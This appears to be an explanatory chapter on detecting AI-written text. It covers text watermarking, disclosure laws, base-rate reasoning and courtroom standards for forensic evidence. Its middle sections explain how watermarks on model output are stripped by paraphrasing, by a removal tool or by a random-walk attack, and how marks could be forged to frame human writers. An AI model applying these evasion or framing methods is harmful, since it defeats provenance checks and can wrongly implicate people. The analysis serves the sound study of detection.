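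A watermark in AI text identifies a model's output, whereas a watermark on a banknote identifies the genuine article. A banknote without a watermark is suspect, but a text without one may have been written by a person or by a model that doesn't mark its output, or someone may have removed the mark. A person passing off watermarked AI text as human only has to remove the watermark, while a counterfeiter has to reproduce one that is difficult to make.

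### Counting the favoured words

A language model often has several good choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do. Normally a random number settles the choice. A watermark settles it with a number that looks random but depends on a secret key. A simple version works like this:

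1. Before each word, the software combines the key with the previous four words and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division changes from word to word.
2. When the model has a real choice, the software tilts it towards the favoured words.
3. Later, anyone with the key can repeat the divisions for a finished text and count how many of its words were favoured. This doesn't require the model.

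In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 will be favoured by chance. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. Suppose the count is 130. The z-score is the number of standard deviations above the expected count:

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.24

An unmarked text would reach 130 or more about once in 70,000 times. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% could flag any count of 117 or more. The calculation treats each word as a separate coin toss. Repeated phrases break that assumption because the same five words always give the same result, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

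Watermarks are harder to detect in shorter texts. If 65% of the words are favoured in a text of 50 words instead of 200, the z-score is only about 2.1, which is too low for the detector to flag the text at a 1% false positive rate.

The false positive rate of a watermark detector depends on the key rather than on a collection of human writing. The key divides the vocabulary without regard to style, so someone who writes formally or in a second language is no more likely than anyone else to use the favoured words. This is a large advantage over trained classifiers, whose error rates can vary with the writer and the genre.

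### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each word through a knockout tournament. In the paper's three-round example, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, and some may be the same word. The software pairs them off, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are settled at random. The four winners meet in a second round with new scores, and the last one left after the third round becomes the next word. A detector later averages the scores of all the words in a text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives the detector more evidence from each word.

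The method needs the model to have more than one likely word to choose from, as a single round with two candidates shows. If the model is evenly split between "overcast" and "grey", the two candidates differ half the time. When they differ, the winner scores 1 in three cases out of four, since it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When they are the same word, the average score is 0.5, as in unmarked text. The overall average is therefore 0.625. If the model is 95% sure of one word, the candidates differ only 9.5% of the time and the average falls to about 0.524. A passage full of facts, sums or computer code has many such predictable words, so its mark is weak.

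The tournament doesn't favour either word in the long run, because the key favours "overcast" in some contexts and "grey" in others. To test whether users would notice any loss of quality, Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its chatbot, Gemini. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% between watermarked and unwatermarked text, and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

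That field test is good evidence that the watermark didn't noticeably harm the answers, but it didn't measure detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on smaller models answering everyday questions, and found that SynthID-Text outperformed two earlier methods.

By late 2026, the other large American chatbot companies had followed Google. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October, but is adding it by default only to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's results. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens. It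 did substantially worse on mathematics.

These detection rates are lower than those of the best classifiers on unaltered text, though the test passages were different. But a watermark detector can identify which company's model was involved, and it doesn't rely on AI text sounding like AI.

### What a mark proves

A watermark marks the words a model chooses, regardless of whose ideas they express. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark just as an essay written from a one-line prompt would. Pangram 4, by contrast, rarely flagged human text that a model had translated.

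Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a watermark may show up even if Claude only proofread a human text. Anthropic adds in its own explanation that a few corrections may be too little to detect. The result depends on how much Claude changed and how long the text is. Anthropic also says that a watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

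### Removing and forging marks

Rijo's figure of 17% is the detection rate for OpenAI's watermark after someone changes a quarter of the words. The simple scheme above may explain the steep drop. In that scheme, a word still counts as evidence only if it and the four words before it are all unchanged. If a quarter of the words change at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the example, the 30 extra favoured words would drop to about seven, and the z-score would fall from 4.2 to about 1. OpenAI hasn't published enough about textGrain to show whether it fails in the same way.

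A scheme that used only the previous word would survive editing better. If each word has a 75% chance of being left unchanged, the chance that both words survive would be 0.75², or 56%. But an outsider could work out the favoured words more easily by collecting a lot of marked text and counting which words follow which.

People can also avoid the watermark altogether by running an open-weight model on their own computer. The watermark is part of the software that picks the words, so they can leave it out. They can also use such a model to paraphrase watermarked text from a stronger one. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, reports that a developer named Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

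A forged mark could frame a human writer. Someone who has learned enough of the favoured words could write a text that overuses them. An attacker who doesn't know the key could instead paste a colleague's article into a chatbot, ask for a light rewrite and circulate the marked version under her name. The colleague's best defence would be a dated copy of the original.

These attacks make it risky to let everyone check for the mark. As with any public detector, people could revise marked text until it passed. They could also revise human text until the detector found a mark. A hologram doesn't have this problem, because knowing what it looks like doesn't make it easy to reproduce. OpenAI has restricted its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing missed watermarks and false positives. But teachers and editors without access can't use the mark. Scott Aaronson, who proposed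 this family of watermarks in 2022, said he was "disappointed" that the public still had no effective tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own output*).

### Whether any watermark can last

Better engineering may not prevent watermark removal. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark from a generative model's output without seriously damaging the output's quality.

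Their proof makes two main assumptions about the attacker. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed text is still about as good as the original. The attacker must also have a way of making small changes, such as asking another model to rewrite a sentence, that often preserve the quality and can eventually lead from any good answer to almost any other. The attack then goes as follows:

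1. Make a small random change to the marked text.
2. Keep the change if the text is still good enough, and otherwise undo it.
3. Repeat until the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same prompt.

The final text then reveals almost nothing about the text the attacker started with. Most good answers can't carry the watermark, or the detector would also flag a large share of good answers written by people, so the final text is unlikely to carry it either. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the original.

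Real attackers may not meet these conditions. A long essay has so many good alternatives that an attacker making small changes might need an impractically long time to move among them, and the text could keep traces of its origin during that time. A program that judges quality will also make mistakes, which can add up over hundreds of changes. These objections don't refute the proof, but they limit what it implies about how much effort an attack would take.

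Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three watermarks for language models and removed all three with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. That seems right at least for judging quality, since better models are usually better at it.

A student rarely needs an elaborate attack to remove a watermark, because paraphrasing the text with a model that doesn't add one may be enough. Watermarks are most useful against people who paste in a chatbot's answer without changing it much, though that could still be a lot of people.

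### Marking laws in late 2026

Companies have little commercial reason to mark text if their customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't. The European Union now requires all companies to do so, while China and California have different rules.

| Law | In force | Plain text covered? | Main marking duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes | Mark output so that software can identify it as AI-generated |
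| China's AI labelling measures | Since 1 September 2025 | Yes | Add a visible label to text, and a hidden one to file metadata |
| California AI Transparency Act | Since 2 August 2026 | No | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio |

The EU's later date comes from an extension that lawmakers adopted in June 2026 (Ropes & Gray, *You talkin' to me*). The law applies to American companies if people in the EU use their output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). It exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

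A voluntary code of practice specifies how to mark text, which the EU AI Act itself does not. About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Signatories must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), so a short email or product review can go unmarked. At about that length, OpenAI's detector misses roughly one in five psychology passages, even when nobody has edited them.

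Under the code, companies must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge, with guaranteed access for groups such as journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. OpenAI's case-by-case approval looks narrower, though the company calls its approach phased. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, so that users don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

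The EU separately requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. This rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that edits its columns in the usual way could therefore publish an AI-written column without a label.

China's rules call for a label on AI-written text that is more visible but easier to remove. The notice can appear at the start, middle or end of a text, and a user can leave it out when copying the words. Copying only the words also leaves out the file's metadata. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

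CREATe suggests that Claude's marking may also help Anthropic comply with the California law. The signed metadata that Claude attaches to images could help with this, but the law doesn't require a mark on plain text.

### Proving that a person wrote something

None of these laws gives a human writer a way to prove authorship. Proving it requires evidence from the writing process, which is closer to the banknote approach because the proof comes with the genuine work.

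The easiest record of origin to obtain is a draft history. Programs like Google Docs save earlier versions automatically, so a teacher can see whether an essay was written over several evenings or pasted in all at once. But a cheat can fake this history by retyping a chatbot's essay, which takes 50 minutes for 2,000 words at 40 words a minute. A more careful cheat could ask the chatbot for an outline, a clumsy first draft and a list of corrections, and enter them on different days. Mark Hofmann forged a handwriting sample for a similar purpose, to make another of his forgeries look authentic.

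**Keystroke logs** record every key a writer presses and when. They are harder to fake by hand, because people tend to pause and revise when composing and type more steadily when copying. But a program could replay a finished essay with invented pauses and mistakes, so anyone who checks logs for signs of copying faces the same kind of contest as someone building an AI detector. Honest writers could also fail such a check if they dictate or type up a handwritten draft.

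Keystroke logs also reveal the most private information. They preserve sentences the writer decided not to show anyone, and a reporter's log might contain the name of a confidential source. Typing rhythm can help identify a person, so a leaked log could expose someone who writes elsewhere under another name.

Writers can reduce this burden with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. A writer could submit the hash of each draft to a time-stamping service as she works and keep the drafts private. If someone later accused her of using AI, she could produce a draft and prove that it existed by the date of its time stamp, but not that she wrote it herself.

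**Supervised writing** is the strongest evidence that a person wrote a text. Rajendhran and colleagues used it to get stories that people had certainly written. A cheat has to smuggle in a phone, send someone else or memorize an AI-written answer to a question known in advance, and a supervisor can make each of these difficult. But nobody can supervise a novel or a doctoral thesis from start to finish. Supervising people at home usually means a webcam in a bedroom and software that monitors the screen. An hour under exam conditions also doesn't test the same skills as a month of research.

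**"Human-made" certificates** require the least from the writer. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, lets authors use a "Human Authored" mark on a book if they declare that a person wrote it, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. Authors give up almost no privacy, but anyone willing to lie can get the mark. Like the Bank of England's prosecutions, and unlike a hologram, this kind of certificate relies on the penalty for being caught. Adding a digital signature would prove that the author approved that exact text, but she could sign a chatbot's text just as easily.

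## Base rates and what a positive result means

Few students can show supervised drafts or time-stamped files, so a teacher often has to judge a positive result by itself. To do that, she needs to know the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of the essays she tests that are AI-written.

### Counting 10,000 essays

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. The **predictive value**, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written, is 900 out of 990, or 91%.

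If only 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. The predictive value falls to 48%, so slightly more than half of the flagged students wrote their own essays.

This calculation is Bayes' rule. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*,

predictive value = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after a flag equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is 90 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 11.

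| AI-written | Detection rate | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 97.3% | 0.3% | 97 | 30 | 77% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 40 | 90 | 31% |

The third row uses the average rates that Rajendhran and colleagues measured for Pangram 4. Even with a detector that good, nearly a quarter of the flags would be wrong if AI essays were rare.

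A 1% false positive rate means that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts. People often take it to mean that a flagged student is 99% certain to have cheated, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Edelman's *Burden of Proof* describes a California case from the 1960s in which a prosecutor calculated that only one couple in 12 million would match the witnesses' description of two robbers. At best, that was the chance that a random couple would match, not the chance that the couple on trial were innocent.

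A teacher might test only the essays she already finds suspicious. If her suspicions are better than chance, the base rate of AI-written text is higher among those essays, and a flag is more likely to be correct. But if she suspected an essay because its prose was smooth and predictable, and the detector flags it for the same reason, she is counting the same evidence twice.

### When AI users disguise their text

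In the last row of the table, most AI users disguise their text, and the detector catches only 4% of AI users. GPTZero did about that badly on one set of humanized abstracts. The detector still flags 90 honest students, because nothing the other students do changes an honest student's essay, but it now flags only 40 AI users instead of 900. The share of flagged students who are innocent therefore rises from 9% to 69%, and anyone who still treats a flag as near proof will be wrong most of the time.

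Once AI essays are disguised, passing the test is also little evidence that a person wrote the essay. When the detector caught 90% of AI essays, about 1% of the essays it didn't flag were AI-written. With disguise, that share rises to 9.7%, just below the share among all the essays tested.

A university could easily mistake the fall in flags from 990 to 130 for a collapse in AI use, though the number of AI essays hasn't changed. If it lowers the threshold to catch more of them, it may make its flags less reliable. Suppose a lower threshold triples the detection rate to 12% but raises the false positive rate to 5%. The detector then flags 120 AI essays and 450 human ones, so only 21% of its flags are correct.

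### Forty honest essays

A student hands in many essays, and each one could be falsely flagged. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Out of 1,000 such students, about 61 would get two or more false flags, and seven or eight would get three or more.

Errors may instead be concentrated among certain writers, as they were among English learners in the 2023 tests. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of the essays by one honest student in 20, and none by anyone else. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, and the 1,000 students still get about 400 false flags, but 50 students get all of them, about eight each.

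Clustering spares most honest students from false flags but makes the rest look very guilty. Eight false flags in 40 essays is typical for those 50 students, but a dean who assumes that errors are independent would calculate the chance of eight or more as less than one in 100 million.

### The Howland will

A Harvard mathematician made the dean's mistake in an American federal court in the 1860s. Hetty Robinson, later known as Hetty Green, was suing over the estate of her aunt, Sylvia Ann Howland, who had left about $2 million, roughly half of it in trust for Robinson. Robinson produced an earlier will that gave her everything, with an added page that revoked all other wills. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*, the executor's experts testified that somebody had traced the signature on the added page from the genuine one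 on the will.

One of these experts was the mathematician Benjamin Peirce. His son Charles had compared 42 of Howland's signatures in pairs, laying one over the other and counting how many of the 30 downstrokes coincided. On average, six did, or one in five. In the disputed pair, all 30 did. Peirce treated the strokes as independent, multiplied the 30 probabilities, and testified that such a match would occur by chance once in 2,666 millions of millions of millions. One-fifth to the 30th power is closer to one in 931 millions of millions of millions, but this error matters much less than his decision to multiply.

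Peirce wrongly assumed that the matches were independent. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if one match doesn't make another more likely. According to an article in Significance, the statisticians Paul Meier and Sandy Zabell objected in 1980 that the 30 matches were probably not independent. If two signatures have the same size, slant and spacing, and the first ten strokes coincide, the next ten probably will too.

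Suppose, for example, that in one pair out of 1,000, Howland wrote so similarly that each stroke had a 90% chance of matching. All 30 strokes would match in about 4% of those pairs, or about one in 24,000 of all pairs. Peirce checked that his formula fitted the numbers of matches in ordinary pairs, but 42 signatures make only 861 pairs, far too few to measure how often all 30 match.

Peirce may still have been right that the signature was traced. A tracing would match nearly every time, so a match would be strong evidence of tracing even if the chance of a coincidental match were one in 24,000. The court never decided whether the signature was traced. Justice Clifford dismissed the suit because Massachusetts law barred Robinson from testifying about a contract with someone who had died, and her claim failed without that testimony.

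### The Dreyfus affair

In 1894 a French court-martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of passing military secrets to Germany. The main document was an unsigned letter found in the German embassy. Another officer, Esterhazy, had written it. *Revisiting Dreyfus* (Kaye, 2007) describes how Alphonse Bertillon, head of the Paris police's identification bureau, attributed the letter to Dreyfus. Bertillon claimed that Dreyfus had made it look like a forgery of his own handwriting so that he could say he had been framed.

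Part of Bertillon's proof concerned where words fell on the page. He drew vertical lines five millimetres apart over the letter and looked at the long words that occurred more than once. He found four coincidences of position among their 26 beginnings and endings. He put the chance of each at 0.2, and so the chance of all four at 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

France's highest court later asked three mathematicians to examine this work. Darboux, Appel and Poincaré (1904), in *Report of the Experts*, pointed out that 0.0016 is the chance of four coincidences in four attempts. Bertillon had 26 attempts, and they put the chance of four coincidences among those at 0.7. (The exact chance of four or more is about 0.79. It would be only about 0.25 with 13 attempts, the number Kaye gives.) Poincaré drafted the report, according to Mansuy and Mazliak's *Introduction au rapport de Poincaré pour le procès en cassation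 de Dreyfus*.

Bertillon chose his coincidences after seeing them and didn't count all the others he could have noticed. Statisticians call this mistake the multiple comparisons problem. The report compares it to a lottery, where any particular number was unlikely to win but some number had to. A teacher makes a similar mistake if she runs an essay through a detector one paragraph at a time and reports only the paragraph it flagged. With 20 paragraphs and a 1% false positive rate for each, a human-written essay has an 18% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent.

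Bertillon's method also failed a test on text of known origin. At Dreyfus's second court-martial, in 1899, an expert applied it to a page of Bertillon's own report and wrongly concluded that the page was a forgery. A Major Corps had found equally impressive coincidences in the letter that supported a different theory of how Dreyfus had forged it. Darboux and colleagues observed that the two theories were incompatible, so at least one set of coincidences had to be due to chance.

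Their report also explains why even a correct calculation couldn't have given the probability that Dreyfus was guilty. Suppose someone draws a white ball from one of two urns, one with 90% white balls and the other with 10%. If both urns were equally likely to be chosen, the chance that the ball came from the first is 90%. With ten urns of the first kind and one of the second, it is about 99%. The answer depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of urns of each kind. Nobody knew the equivalent figure for Dreyfus, so the mathematicians said that an expert could at most state how much a coincidence changed the odds. Even that required knowing how often a forger using the system Bertillon alleged would produce such a coincidence, and nobody knew that either.

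Kaye disputes the claim, often made by legal writers, that the Dreyfus case proves bad mathematics can overwhelm a court. The army had used fabricated evidence and a secret file, most accounts of the first trial give Bertillon little weight, and people at the second trial laughed at his method. Edelman also doubts that Bertillon's testimony changed the outcome.

### How much text is AI-written

Researchers can at least estimate the base rate for AI text, although it varies greatly with the kind of writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a sample of 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimates that AI had written or edited the text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. Since January 2025 the share had risen by about eight percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses,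 and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, such as the Internet Archive. The same paper cites an audit by Russell and colleagues, who detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly at small local papers.

For scientific papers, *MELD* (2026) uses a detector threshold that only 1% of comparable texts from 2016 to 2022 exceeded. In 2023, 4.1% of sections of papers on the preprint server arXiv exceeded it, and in the first seven months of 2026, 25.4% did. Medical journals seem to have less AI text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles, or 2.7%. The articles go back to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the recent share is probably higher. Only six of the 195 disclosed using AI. Nine other articles disclosed it but weren't flagged, so the count probably misses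 some light use.

According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), Pangram estimated that about 21% of the official peer reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that such counts probably understate AI assistance, because many reviewers form their own judgment and have a model polish the wording. That study's classifier was also trained on AI reviews from only one model, so it could miss reviews by other models.

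Student work is harder to measure. Surveys can ask students whether they use AI, but a student who asked a chatbot to explain a theory and one who submitted an essay it wrote might both say yes. A detector company can count the flagged essays among those that schools send it, but those schools may not be typical, and the count includes the detector's errors. None of the shares above can stand in for the base rate in a particular class, because even within one course a supervised exam might have almost no AI text while a take-home essay has a lot.

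### Estimating a share without judging each text

A university can estimate how many of its essays are AI-written without knowing which ones they are. The flagged share consists of correctly flagged AI essays and wrongly flagged human ones, so rearranging the earlier count gives

AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the first example, the detector flagged 990 of the 10,000 essays, or 9.9%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 89% gives the correct share of AI-written essays, 10%. The 90 false flags do no harm here, because the university only needs to know how many there are.

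The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the university knows the two error rates. When the share of AI-written essays is small, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 2% of essays and catches 90% of AI-written ones. If its false positive rate is 1%, about 1.1% of the essays are AI-written, but if the rate is 2%, none are.

The detection rate usually matters more when a larger share of text is flagged. In *MELD*, 25.4% of sections were flagged. With a false positive rate of 1%, the AI share is about 25% if the detector catches all AI text and about 50% if it catches half. The true share is lower if the false positive rate has risen since 2022.

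The web estimate uses a more elaborate version of the formula to address these problems. The researchers ran an open version of Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages. They estimated false positives from pages that predate 2022 and detection rates from texts of known origin. Their model lets the false positive rate vary with language, length and type of site, and change after 2022. The final range of 22.9% to 24.4% includes the uncertainty in these rates. They weighted the results to match the whole collection because they had oversampled some rare kinds of site. The narrow range still depends on the test texts resembling the AI text that people publish.

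Disguised text makes even these estimates unreliable. When the detector caught 4% of AI essays, it flagged 1.3% of all essays. The formula still estimates that AI wrote 10% of the essays, but only if the university somehow knows that the detection rate is 4%. Even then, sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 3% to 17%. If the true false positive rate were 1.3% instead of 1%, all 130 flags could be mistakes.

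### Art and old documents

For art and historical documents, the base rate is mostly unknown. A laboratory's results can't establish it, because owners and buyers mostly send in works that somebody already doubts. Suppose 2% of 10,000 paintings on sale are fake, and that half of the fakes but only 1% of the genuine paintings go to a laboratory. The laboratory receives 100 fakes and 98 genuine paintings, so about half the paintings it tests are fake. People sometimes repeat that half of the art on the market is fake, but laboratory results like these wouldn't support that claim. A figure for the whole market would require a random sample of works and a reliable verdict on each, and reliable verdicts are often missing.

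This uncertainty can change how much an expert's opinion is worth. If an expert rejects 80% of fakes and 10% of genuine works, her rejections are right 89% of the time when half the works she sees are fake, but only 14% of the time when 2% are.

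## Detection evidence in court

In American courts, a judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert's testimony, and the jurors then decide how much of it to believe. Judges have made this decision about handwriting examiners for generations, under rules that have become stricter. They have mostly not had to make it about AI-text detectors, because schools and universities use the detectors in hearings where those rules don't apply.

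### How judges decide which experts to hear

In 1923 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The judge at James Frye's murder trial had refused to let an expert testify about Frye's test. The appeals court agreed with the judge because specialists in the field had not generally accepted the technique. Many American courts adopted this "general acceptance" standard, and some state courts, including New York's, still use it. Under this standard, judges don't have to evaluate the science themselves, but they still have to decide whose acceptance counts. If the specialists all earn their living from a technique, their approval is poor evidence that it works.

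The Supreme Court replaced the test in federal courts in 1993 with its ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Federal judges now had to assess reliability themselves, and the Court suggested five questions:

- Can anyone test the technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it been through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
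- Do standards control how people apply it?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to experts who rely on experience more than science. Judges can choose which of the five questions suit the case.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets out these requirements. The rule was amended in 2023, partly because many judges had left doubts about an expert's methods for jurors to weigh, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Whoever calls the expert must now persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Good average results therefore aren't enough if the expert used the method on material it doesn't suit.

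### Handwriting examiners

Handwriting examiners had little trouble with the general acceptance test. In 1935 their testimony helped convict Bruno Hauptmann of murdering the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. By 1960 a federal appeals court had called the admissibility of such testimony "well settled".

In 1989 the legal scholars Michael Risinger, Mark Denbeaux and Michael Saks looked for evidence that handwriting examiners could do what they claimed. They found only a handful of proficiency tests, with unimpressive results, and argued that judges had let examiners testify largely because earlier judges had done so.

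The criticism reached a federal court in New York in *United States v. Starzecpyzel* (1995), a case about stolen art and allegedly forged signatures. Judge Lawrence McKenna agreed that examiners had not convincingly shown their accuracy, and concluded that their work was not science. But he reasoned that *Daubert* covered only scientific testimony, so he admitted the examiner under an easier test, as a person with a practical skill, comparable to a harbour pilot. The Supreme Court rejected this limit on *Daubert* four years later in *Kumho*.

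In *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002), prosecutors in Arizona wanted William Flynn to testify that one defendant had filled in most of a loan application and had probably filled in a tax form. Flynn was the examiner who had worked out why Mark Hofmann's ink cracked. Saks testified for the defence that nobody had shown handwriting identification to be reliable, though he didn't argue that it was unreliable.

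The government first tried to prove that everyone's handwriting is unique. It cited a study in which a computer matched samples from 1,500 people with 98% accuracy. Judge Martone answered that this showed only that very few of those 1,500 people wrote alike. The government also had four studies of identical twins, but none had tested whether document examiners could tell twins apart. In two of them, the person judging the writing knew which samples came from twins. The FBI study later tested examiners on twins, and they made false matches more often with twins than with other writers.

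The government did better with Moshe Kam's tests, which persuaded Martone that examiners made far fewer false matches than lay people. He let Flynn point out similarities and differences between the documents, but barred him from saying who had written them, or even how likely it was that a defendant had.

Martone's compromise fits the evidence poorly. He excluded examiners' conclusions about who wrote a document, which Kam had tested. He let examiners point out similarities, but Kam's results didn't show that this helps jurors reach better conclusions. Martone also gave uniqueness too much importance when he reasoned that examiners would know how to identify writing without error if every person's were unique. Even then, an examiner with half a page of writing could confuse two people who write similarly. Examiners could also be accurate enough to help a jury even if a few people wrote identically.

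Martone counted nine earlier rulings in which federal trial judges had directly considered handwriting testimony under *Daubert* and *Kumho*. Four excluded it, three admitted it without a conclusion about authorship, and two admitted it in full. One of the exclusions, *United States v. Fujii* (2000), involved a writer who had learned to print English in Japan, where pupils learn a uniform style. An examiner's general experience was little help in telling such writers apart. Similarly, an AI detector's average error rate may not hold for people writing in a second language.

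Those nine rulings make judges look more sceptical than they were, because examiners whom nobody challenged don't appear in them. Appeals courts have also been much more welcoming. Two had upheld full testimony by 2002, without discussing its reliability. In *United States v. Prime* (2005), the appeals court that covers Arizona also upheld full testimony, and noted that all six federal appeals courts to consider the question had allowed such testimony. So courts have most often admitted handwriting testimony, sometimes with limits on what the examiner could conclude. Judges still sometimes exclude it entirely, as Judge Jed Rakoff did in New York in 2016. An appeals court asks only whether the trial judge's choice was reasonable, so its approval isn't a finding that examiners are accurate.

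Courts admitted handwriting testimony long before there was evidence that it was accurate. Kam published his pilot study in 1994, nearly sixty years after Hauptmann's trial. In that study, seven FBI-trained examiners made four errors and ten lay people made 247. Later studies mostly confirmed that examiners had a real skill, but judges who admitted their testimony in 1935 or 1960 couldn't have known that. English appeal judges took a similar risk when they relied on cusum in 1991, and tests published a year later showed that it didn't work.

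### A proposed rule for machine evidence

A police officer can run a facial-recognition program and report the result without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 might not apply, because the officer isn't testifying as an expert. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. Under the draft, a machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's standards if it would count as expert testimony from a person. The committee's examples include a program that compares two works of art.

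The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department thought existing rules covered machine-generated evidence. The draft was published in August, and the committee had received more than 70 written comments by February 2026.

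Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, describes a mixed response to the draft rule. Some people thought it was too early for a rule because there was no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system, or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

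In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Someone with only a printout from an AI-text detector would usually fail that test in federal court. The draft went back for further study in June.

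The committee met again in Boston on 15 October, but Rule 707 is still a draft. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI.

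The Boston meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft, Rule 901(c), addresses. At present, testimony from someone familiar with an item is usually enough to get it admitted as authentic. Under the draft, anyone who claims an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence of that. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers documents as well as recordings.

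Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes eight kinds of evidence that the committee's reporter suggested a challenger could use, such as inconsistent time stamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the item. At most two of the eight concern what people can see or hear in the item itself, so the draft relies mainly on provenance. Shira Anderson of OpenAI, a panellist, told the committee that she didn't expect there ever to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Deepfake challenges are still rare, or at least rarely noticed. Only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

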